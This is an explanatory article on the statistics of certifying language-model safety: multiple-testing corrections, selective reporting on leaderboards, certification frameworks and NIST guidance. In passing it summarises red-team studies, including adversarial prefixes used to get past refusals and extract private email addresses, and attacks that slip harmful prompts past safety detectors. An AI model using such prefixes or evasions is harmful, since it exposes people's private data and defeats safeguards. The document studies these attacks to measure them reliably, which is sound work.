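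To keep the headline's chance of error below 5 percent for 20 models, the group can allow each lower bound a 0.25 percent chance of error. The group then needs to see at least ten failures from a model, rather than seven, before it can say that the model's failure rate is above 1 percent. The same caution applies to anyone who picks the highest lower bound from C3LLM's results, since each harmful goal has its own 95 percent interval.

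The highest *upper* bound needs no such correction. The upper bound for the model that is truly the worst has at least a 95 percent chance of being true, and the highest of the 20 upper bounds is at least as high. The group can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that none of the 20 models has a failure rate above that highest bound.

### Dividing the 5 percent among planned runs

A tester can divide the 5 percent among planned runs, just as among planned looks. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. With ten runs, each gets 0.5 percent, so a clean run must satisfy 0.99^n ≤ 0.005, which raises the requirement from 299 prompts to 528. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent then has a 4.85 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent runs.

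| Planned runs | Error allowed per run | Clean prompts needed in a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 986 |

Multiplying the number of runs by ten adds only 229 prompts to each run. The correction is valid however similar the runs are, so ten model versions can all answer the same 528 prompts. If the runs are independent, an exact calculation lowers the requirement only to 525 prompts.

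For testing a single model, however, one large run is better than repeated small ones. A model that fails on 0.5 percent of prompts has a 52 percent chance of passing at least one of ten 528-prompt runs. It has a 92 percent chance of passing a single run of 2,990 prompts that allows up to 20 failures, and that run uses little more than half as many prompts as the ten combined.

A reader who doesn't know how many runs the tester carried out can instead calculate how many would be enough for the correction to undo the result. Yang and Chen do this for leaderboards, borrowing the idea from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who in 1979 asked how many unpublished negative results it would take to overturn a published finding. For the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they calculate that the evidence for its lead would hold up with at most eight privately tested versions.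 This assumes that the versions' scores were correlated at 0.56 or more and allows for uncertainty in the other estimates.

The calculation for a certificate is simpler. A run of 299 clean answers supports a bound of 0.997 percent on its own, 1.76 percent if it is the best of up to ten runs, and 2.51 percent if it is the best of up to 100. A run of 1,000 clean answers supports "below 1 percent" even if the tester picked it from 1,158 runs. These bounds hold for fresh runs and for versions chosen without using the test prompts, but not for a model that the developer retrained on those prompts.

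### Certifying the choice on fresh prompts

The tester can also choose a version using one sample and certify it using another. A developer with ten versions might send 100 prompts to each, pick the one with the fewest failures, and test only that version on 299 fresh prompts. A careless or biased choice doesn't invalidate the second test, because the fresh prompts played no part in the choice. If the chosen version fails on 1 percent of prompts, it still has only a 4.95 percent chance of getting through the second test without a failure.

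This takes 1,299 answers, compared with 5,280 for testing all ten versions on 528 prompts. It also works after retraining or a change of judge or prompt distribution.

The disadvantage is that the developer gets only one attempt. Even a version with a 0.1 percent failure rate fails the second test about a quarter of the time. Testing the runner-up after that counts as another certification run, so the plan must have set aside part of the 5 percent for it. With the Bonferroni correction, several versions may pass, and the developer can choose among them for speed or usefulness.

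### Corrections in recent work

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, November 2026) applies both repairs to safety filters. Each filter is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to reply BLOCK or ALLOW. The paper's first method, CPS, writes 20 sets of instructions using one group of examples and tests them all on a separate group. It computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks that each version misses. The total allowance for error is 10 percent, split equally so that each of the 20 bounds gets 0.5 percent. Of the versions whose bound is below the chosen limit, CPS selects the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

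The correction matters most when there are few examples. The smaller of the two datasets for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override the model's instructions, had 149 attacks for certification. To certify that a filter misses at most 10 percent of attacks, CPS can allow five misses, whereas an uncorrected bound would allow nine. On the larger dataset, with 903 attacks, the correction lowers the number of misses allowed from 78 to 67. CPS could not certify any instructions in four of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit that the researchers tried.

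Their second method, CRISP, rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, so it must deal with the retraining problem. It draws rewriting examples only from the training data and restricts what information the search gets from the certification data. For each new version, it first computes a bound from the training data. If that bound is below the limit, it checks whether the bound from the certification data is lower still. If it is, CRISP releases only the training bound. Otherwise, it releases a rounded figure based on the certification data, which uses up part of a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

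CRISP certified a filter in all 12 combinations. Jawad and colleagues also divided the larger dataset at random 50 times and ran CRISP each time with a 20 percent limit on missed attacks. It certified a filter 49 times, and all 49 filters stayed within the limit on a separate test set. They missed 9 percent of attacks on average, which suggests that the guarantee is quite conservative, although the 50 divisions reused many of the same examples.

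In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026), Shen corrects for the choice of a threshold. The model states a numerical confidence with each answer. The system uses the answer if that number reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. Shen tried every confidence value from 200 calibration questions as a threshold and divided the 5 percent allowance among them. Of the 22 pairings of 11 small open models with two benchmarks, three were certified at a limit of 20 percent wrong answers, and none at a limit of 10 percent.

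The correction was probably not the main obstacle at 10 percent. If the system uses all 200 answers, an uncorrected bound allows 12 errors, and one corrected for 20 thresholds allows 8. The most accurate model got 8.2 percent of the test questions wrong on its better benchmark, which would mean about 16 errors in 200. A higher threshold could have removed some of them, but the models' stated confidence was a weak guide to which answers were wrong. A larger calibration set would have helped more than dropping the correction.

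Shen's 5 percent applies to each pair separately, so if all 22 pairs had error rates just above the limit, the procedure could issue about one false certificate on average. But Shen also checked the three certified pairs on separate test questions, and 8.1, 10.8 and 14.2 percent of the answers the system used were wrong. These results make it unlikely that the three certificates were due to luck.

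Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, report many bounds without a joint correction. They calculate how many tokens of a harmful prompt an attacker could replace without getting it past a safety detector. To do this, they run the detector on a million randomly altered copies of each prompt and compute a 99 percent lower bound on its average score. They state that the 99 percent confidence level applies to each prompt separately, not to all 50 together.

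If the 50 bounds were independent and each had exactly 99 percent coverage, all of them would be true 60.5 percent of the time. To have 99 percent confidence in all 50 at once, Chen and colleagues would need 99.98 percent confidence in each. With a million copies per prompt, that higher level would less than double the distance between each estimate and its bound. Their main result is an average over the prompts, which is 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. Omitting the adjustment has little effect on this result, because the expected number of false bounds should be at most 0.5 out of 50. The omission would matter more to someone who quoted the prompt with the highest bound.

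### Evidence of selective reporting

The main evidence that AI developers test many versions and publish only the best comes from leaderboards, not certificates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models from users' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They combined several sources covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models.

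The researchers identified 27 private model versions from Meta, tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of all the versions they tested. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much any company gained from being able to choose which scores to publish.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to measure how much luck could contribute to a score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

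Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any developer could test several versions privately. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard.

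Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. The versions in the simulation differed in true ability, so some of the benefit came from finding a better model, which Arena considers a proper use of testing. The rest came from luck, which is also the only part that undermines a certificate's guarantee. But Arena does not dispute in its reply that developers can test many versions and leave most of the scores unpublished. The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first responses skipped over this point, and argued that hiding the other scores also deprives the public of useful information about the developers.

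Arena's planned remedy resembles certification on fresh prompts. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it collected 2,000 new votes.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates the effect of luck on benchmarks with fixed questions. It compares two systems with identical true performance, each of which reports the best score among its candidates. Reporting the best score inflates the result by 1.5 percentage points for a system with three candidates and by 4 points for one with 50, so the system with more candidates appears better.

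Scores can be inflated even if every developer submits one model and publishes the result, because readers pay most attention to the top-ranked model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place at 79.2 percent, and the researchers estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

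Xu and colleagues checked their method on 14 benchmarks by using half of the tasks to find the leader and the other half to score it again. The leader's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. Luck affected this check more than it affects the published rankings because each score used only half of the tasks.

For most places on a crowded leaderboard, small leads are a bigger problem than hidden versions. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked just above one from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one version.

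## What do published certificates and official guidance tell the reader?

Anyone can recompute a Clopper-Pearson bound from the number of prompts and failures. To judge whether the 95 percent confidence level holds, a reader also needs to know when the tester chose the sample size, how many certificates the tester computed, and whether any runs are missing. Three frameworks from the University of Illinois and its partners show how much of this researchers disclose. LLMCert-B tests for bias, and C3LLM tests for dangerous answers in conversations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents the third, a programming language for writing such tests.

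### Lumos

A test in a Lumos program begins with a line that sets the error allowance, the number of samples and the statistical method, for example 0.05, 200 and Clopper-Pearson. The next lines describe how to draw one random prompt, send it to the model and judge the answer. In this example, the computer runs those lines 200 times, from the same starting state each time, and passes the 200 verdicts to the chosen method.

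Prompts come from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. In a test of models that read images, the items include a car, a road barrier, an empty road and two kinds of weather. The program picks the barrier or the empty road at random, and a driving simulator turns the choice into an image. The model then answers whether the car needs to stop. The correct answer follows from the item picked, so the judge only has to compare two pieces of text.

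A reader can find the prompt distribution, the judge, the sample size and the error allowance in one short program. But the program doesn't record how many times the researchers ran it. The samples are independent only if outside tools, such as the judge, don't store answers or carry memory from one sample to the next.

The researchers tested two open models on three driving questions in two kinds of weather. When they asked Qwen2-VL-7B whether a right turn was possible, it answered correctly 83.2 percent of the time in clear weather but 6.0 percent in heavy rain. The 95 percent interval for its accuracy in rain was 3 to 10 percent, which the abstract describes as "incorrect and unsafe responses" at least 90 percent of the time. The road was always clear, so a wrong answer meant saying "no", and the model was usually too cautious. The other model, Llava, made a more dangerous mistake on the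 stopping question when it told a car facing a barrier that the road was clear. A certificate has to define failure because a single error rate can cover both kinds of mistake.

The rain result is also the worst of 12 results. If the researchers divided a 5 percent error allowance among the 12 upper bounds on accuracy, 12 correct answers out of 200 would give an upper bound of about 12 percent, and the headline would be "at least 88 percent" instead of "at least 90 percent."

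Two of the published figures don't fit the stated 200 samples. An accuracy of 83.2 percent would mean 166.4 correct answers. Llava's interval for right turns in rain runs from 0.50 to 0.62, whereas 200 answers with about 56 percent correct would give 0.49 to 0.63. The results table has no counts, so a reader can't tell which figure is wrong.

For the second result, on privacy, Chaudhary and colleagues asked models to complete email addresses from the Enron archive, after random prefixes designed to overcome refusals. For each of ten requests, they drew 50 prefixes and used BEAVER, the program that bounds a model's behaviour on one prompt without sampling answers. They then averaged the bounds over the prefixes and added a margin for sampling error. They conclude "with 95% confidence" that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information.

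The 24 percent figure is an average over ten requests. The lower bound on the chance of a leak was at least 79 percent for three of them and zero for the other seven. The 95 percent confidence level applies to each request separately. Dividing the 5 percent allowance for error among the ten requests, so that the confidence level covers all of them together, would lower the average to about 20 percent. More importantly, the paper reports the same average for Qwen without the adversarial prefixes, so the 24 percent is not evidence that the prefixes caused leaks.

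The model's settings also matter. When the researchers sampled one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval for the probability of a safe answer was 94 to 99 percent. They explain that the sampled answers reflect only those settings, while BEAVER covers every answer the model could generate.

### Sample sizes and numbers of certificates

| | LLMCert-B | C3LLM | Lumos |
|---|---|---|---|
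| Samples per certificate | 50 | 50 | 200 for driving, 50 for privacy |
| How the researchers set the number | A setting chosen by the user | A default, chosen after a trial on one scenario | A number in the program |
| Certificates in the main results | 894 for each open model, 596 for each closed one | 1,632 | 12 for driving, 20 for privacy |
| Form of the headline results | Averages | Medians | Single intervals for driving, averages for privacy |

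The LLMCert-B count comes from 298 sets of prompts, with three kinds of prefix for open models and two for closed ones. The C3LLM count comes from 68 harmful goals, four ways of sampling conversations, and six models.

Wang and colleagues chose 50 samples for C3LLM after trying between 10 and 100 on one randomly chosen scenario. They judged that the interval stabilised at about 50, but it keeps narrowing beyond that. If half of the conversations are harmful, the interval runs from 36 to 64 percent with 50 samples and from 40 to 60 percent with 100. Choosing 50 this way doesn't undermine the confidence level, because they then used 50 for every certificate in the main results.

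The researchers also ran one specification ten times and reported the spread of the bounds, whose medians were 46.2 and 74.5 percent. Repeating a test does no harm when researchers report all the runs, as they did here. They take the small spread as a sign of reliability, but a judge that missed the same failures every time would give equally consistent results.

Neither the C3LLM paper nor the Lumos paper describes a correction for the number of certificates or mentions discarded runs. This is not evidence of misconduct, since researchers who discarded nothing may see no reason to say so. But the reader has to assume there were no other runs.

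With 1,632 intervals at 95 percent confidence, as many as 82 could be false on average. A few false intervals hardly affect a median, but they can matter when researchers count unusual results. Wang and colleagues counted how often C3LLM's lower bound was more than 5 percentage points above the rate of harmful conversations in a fixed test. For cybercrime, this happened in 38 of 160 cases for Mistral Large and in two of 160 for gpt-oss-120b. Each lower bound has up to a 2.5 percent chance of being false, so up to four of the 160 could be false on average. Chance could therefore explain both gpt-oss-120b cases but not Mistral Large's 38.

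### How the papers word the 95 percent

According to the Lumos paper, the interval "contains the true probability p with probability" 1 − δ, where δ is the error allowance. This is correct before sampling, when the ends of the interval are still random, except that Clopper-Pearson coverage is usually higher than 1 − δ. Once a reader fills in the numbers, the sentence becomes "the interval from 3 to 10 percent contains the true probability with probability 95 percent", which is the fundamental confidence fallacy. A safer version is "before sampling, the procedure has at least a 95 percent chance of producing an interval that contains p".

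Chaudhary and colleagues write LLMCert-B's guarantee as Pr(p is in the interval) ≥ 1 − γ, where γ is the error allowance. The formula correctly includes "at least", but it helps only readers who know that the interval is random and p is fixed.

Wang and colleagues mostly write "with 95% confidence", but they draw a doubtful conclusion from an example in which the interval for the rate of harmful conversations is 0.4 to 0.6. They infer with high confidence that at least 40 percent of possible conversations can produce a catastrophic answer. That would follow if all conversations were equally likely, but several of their methods make some conversations much more likely than others, so a few common ones could account for the whole 40 percent. In an article for general readers, Wang's co-authors at Amazon describe the method as "assigning a probability to an attack rate". Readers could easily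 take that to mean a posterior probability, which the method does not calculate.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or only on pass-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They recommend calling such a rate an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" instead of a probability, because readers tend to apply a probability to situations the benchmark never tested. A certificate refers to a probability, the failure rate on a named distribution, but its author should still report the observed count separately from the bound.

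Yu and colleagues also show why the distribution matters. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. The researchers weighted these rates by how common each topic was in a collection of real conversations and estimated about one such failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 15,000 for hate or toxicity. The failure rate for hate or toxicity was about twice the rate for self-harm on the test prompts, but about six times as high in estimated use.

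### Guidance from NIST

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

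The same answers can support a claim about the tested prompts without supporting it for a wider population. Suppose the 299 prompts in the running example are a fixed benchmark that the tester assembled by hand, and the model answers each one independently. If its average failure probability on those prompts is 1 percent, the chance of 299 clean answers is at most 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. The chance is lower when the failures are concentrated on a few prompts, and it is zero if, for example, three prompts always fail. So 299 clean answers support the claim that the average failure probability on those prompts is below 1 percent, however the tester chose them. They support that claim for a wider population only if the prompts are a random sample from it.

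NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives 95 percent intervals for accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark that includes biology, chemistry and physics questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the larger population of questions, are wider than those for accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions because they allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger population.

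Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gives narrower intervals but needs more assumptions. It can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. On two tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies, a group of models scored about 83 percent on average. On the table task, their answers to any one question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from question to question. For a task like that, a tester learns more about the wider population of questions by adding new ones than by repeating old ones.

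NIST released a second document, AI 800-2, as a draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcements of the two documents do not mention stopping rules, discarded runs or the meaning of a confidence level, but they are short summaries.

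### What Amazon reports

Amazon's technical report on its Nova Premier model says that it uses the textbook formula for 95 percent intervals on benchmarks that average right-or-wrong scores. If Amazon had not published the formula, readers could not tell that it is reasonable for a capability score near the middle of the scale but useless for a test with no failures.

Chaudhary and colleagues cite the report on the later Nova 2 models as evidence that large companies have adopted statistical certification. Amazon lists scores without intervals in that report's capability tables. Nova 2 Pro, for example, scores 70.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against 72.8 percent for GPT-5. With 500 tasks, the earlier formula would give Nova's score a margin of plus or minus 4 points, which is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

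### Rewriting the running certificate

Suppose a bank wants to use a chatbot that gave 299 clean answers. A misleading certificate might read:

> Testing shows with 95 percent certainty that this model is more than 99 percent safe.

This turns the confidence level into a probability about the model, and "safe" has no definition. An accurate version is longer:

> Before testing, we decided to send 299 prompts to version 4 of the model, at temperature 1.0, and to certify it only if no answer failed. We drew the prompts independently at random from the messages that customers sent to the bank in October 2026. Our judge, a classifier that had caught 90 of 100 failures identified by people, flagged none of the 299 answers. The one-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the rate at which the classifier flags answers to such messages is 0.997 percent. This was our only certification run,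 and we tested no other versions. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, this procedure would certify the model at most 5 percent of the time, but that 5 percent is not the probability that version 4 exceeds the bound.

The details let the bank check the following:

| Detail | What the bank can check |
|---|---|
| Prompt distribution | Whether October's messages resemble current ones. The bank can also test 299 new messages, and seven or more flagged answers would be good evidence of a rate above 1 percent. |
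| Model version and settings | Whether the model it is buying is the one tested. |
| Judge | How many failures the test may have missed. If the judge catches 90 percent of them, the bound on real failures is about 1.1 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in the 90 percent. |
| Sample size and failures | The arithmetic: 1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.997 percent. |
| Stopping rule | Whether the fixed-sample formula applies. A tester who was ready to continue after a failure needed a different one. |
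| Number of runs | Whether the bound needs a correction. For the best of ten runs it would be 1.76 percent. |
| Error allowance | Whether the bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided interval would be 1.23 percent. |

The bank can't confirm the stopping rule or the number of runs from the test results alone. The tester could document the stopping rule by giving a third party a dated plan before sending the first prompt. The company hosting the model could document the number of runs by supplying a log of every call the tester made. If the log shows 2,990 calls instead of 299, the bank can ask for the results of the other 2,691.
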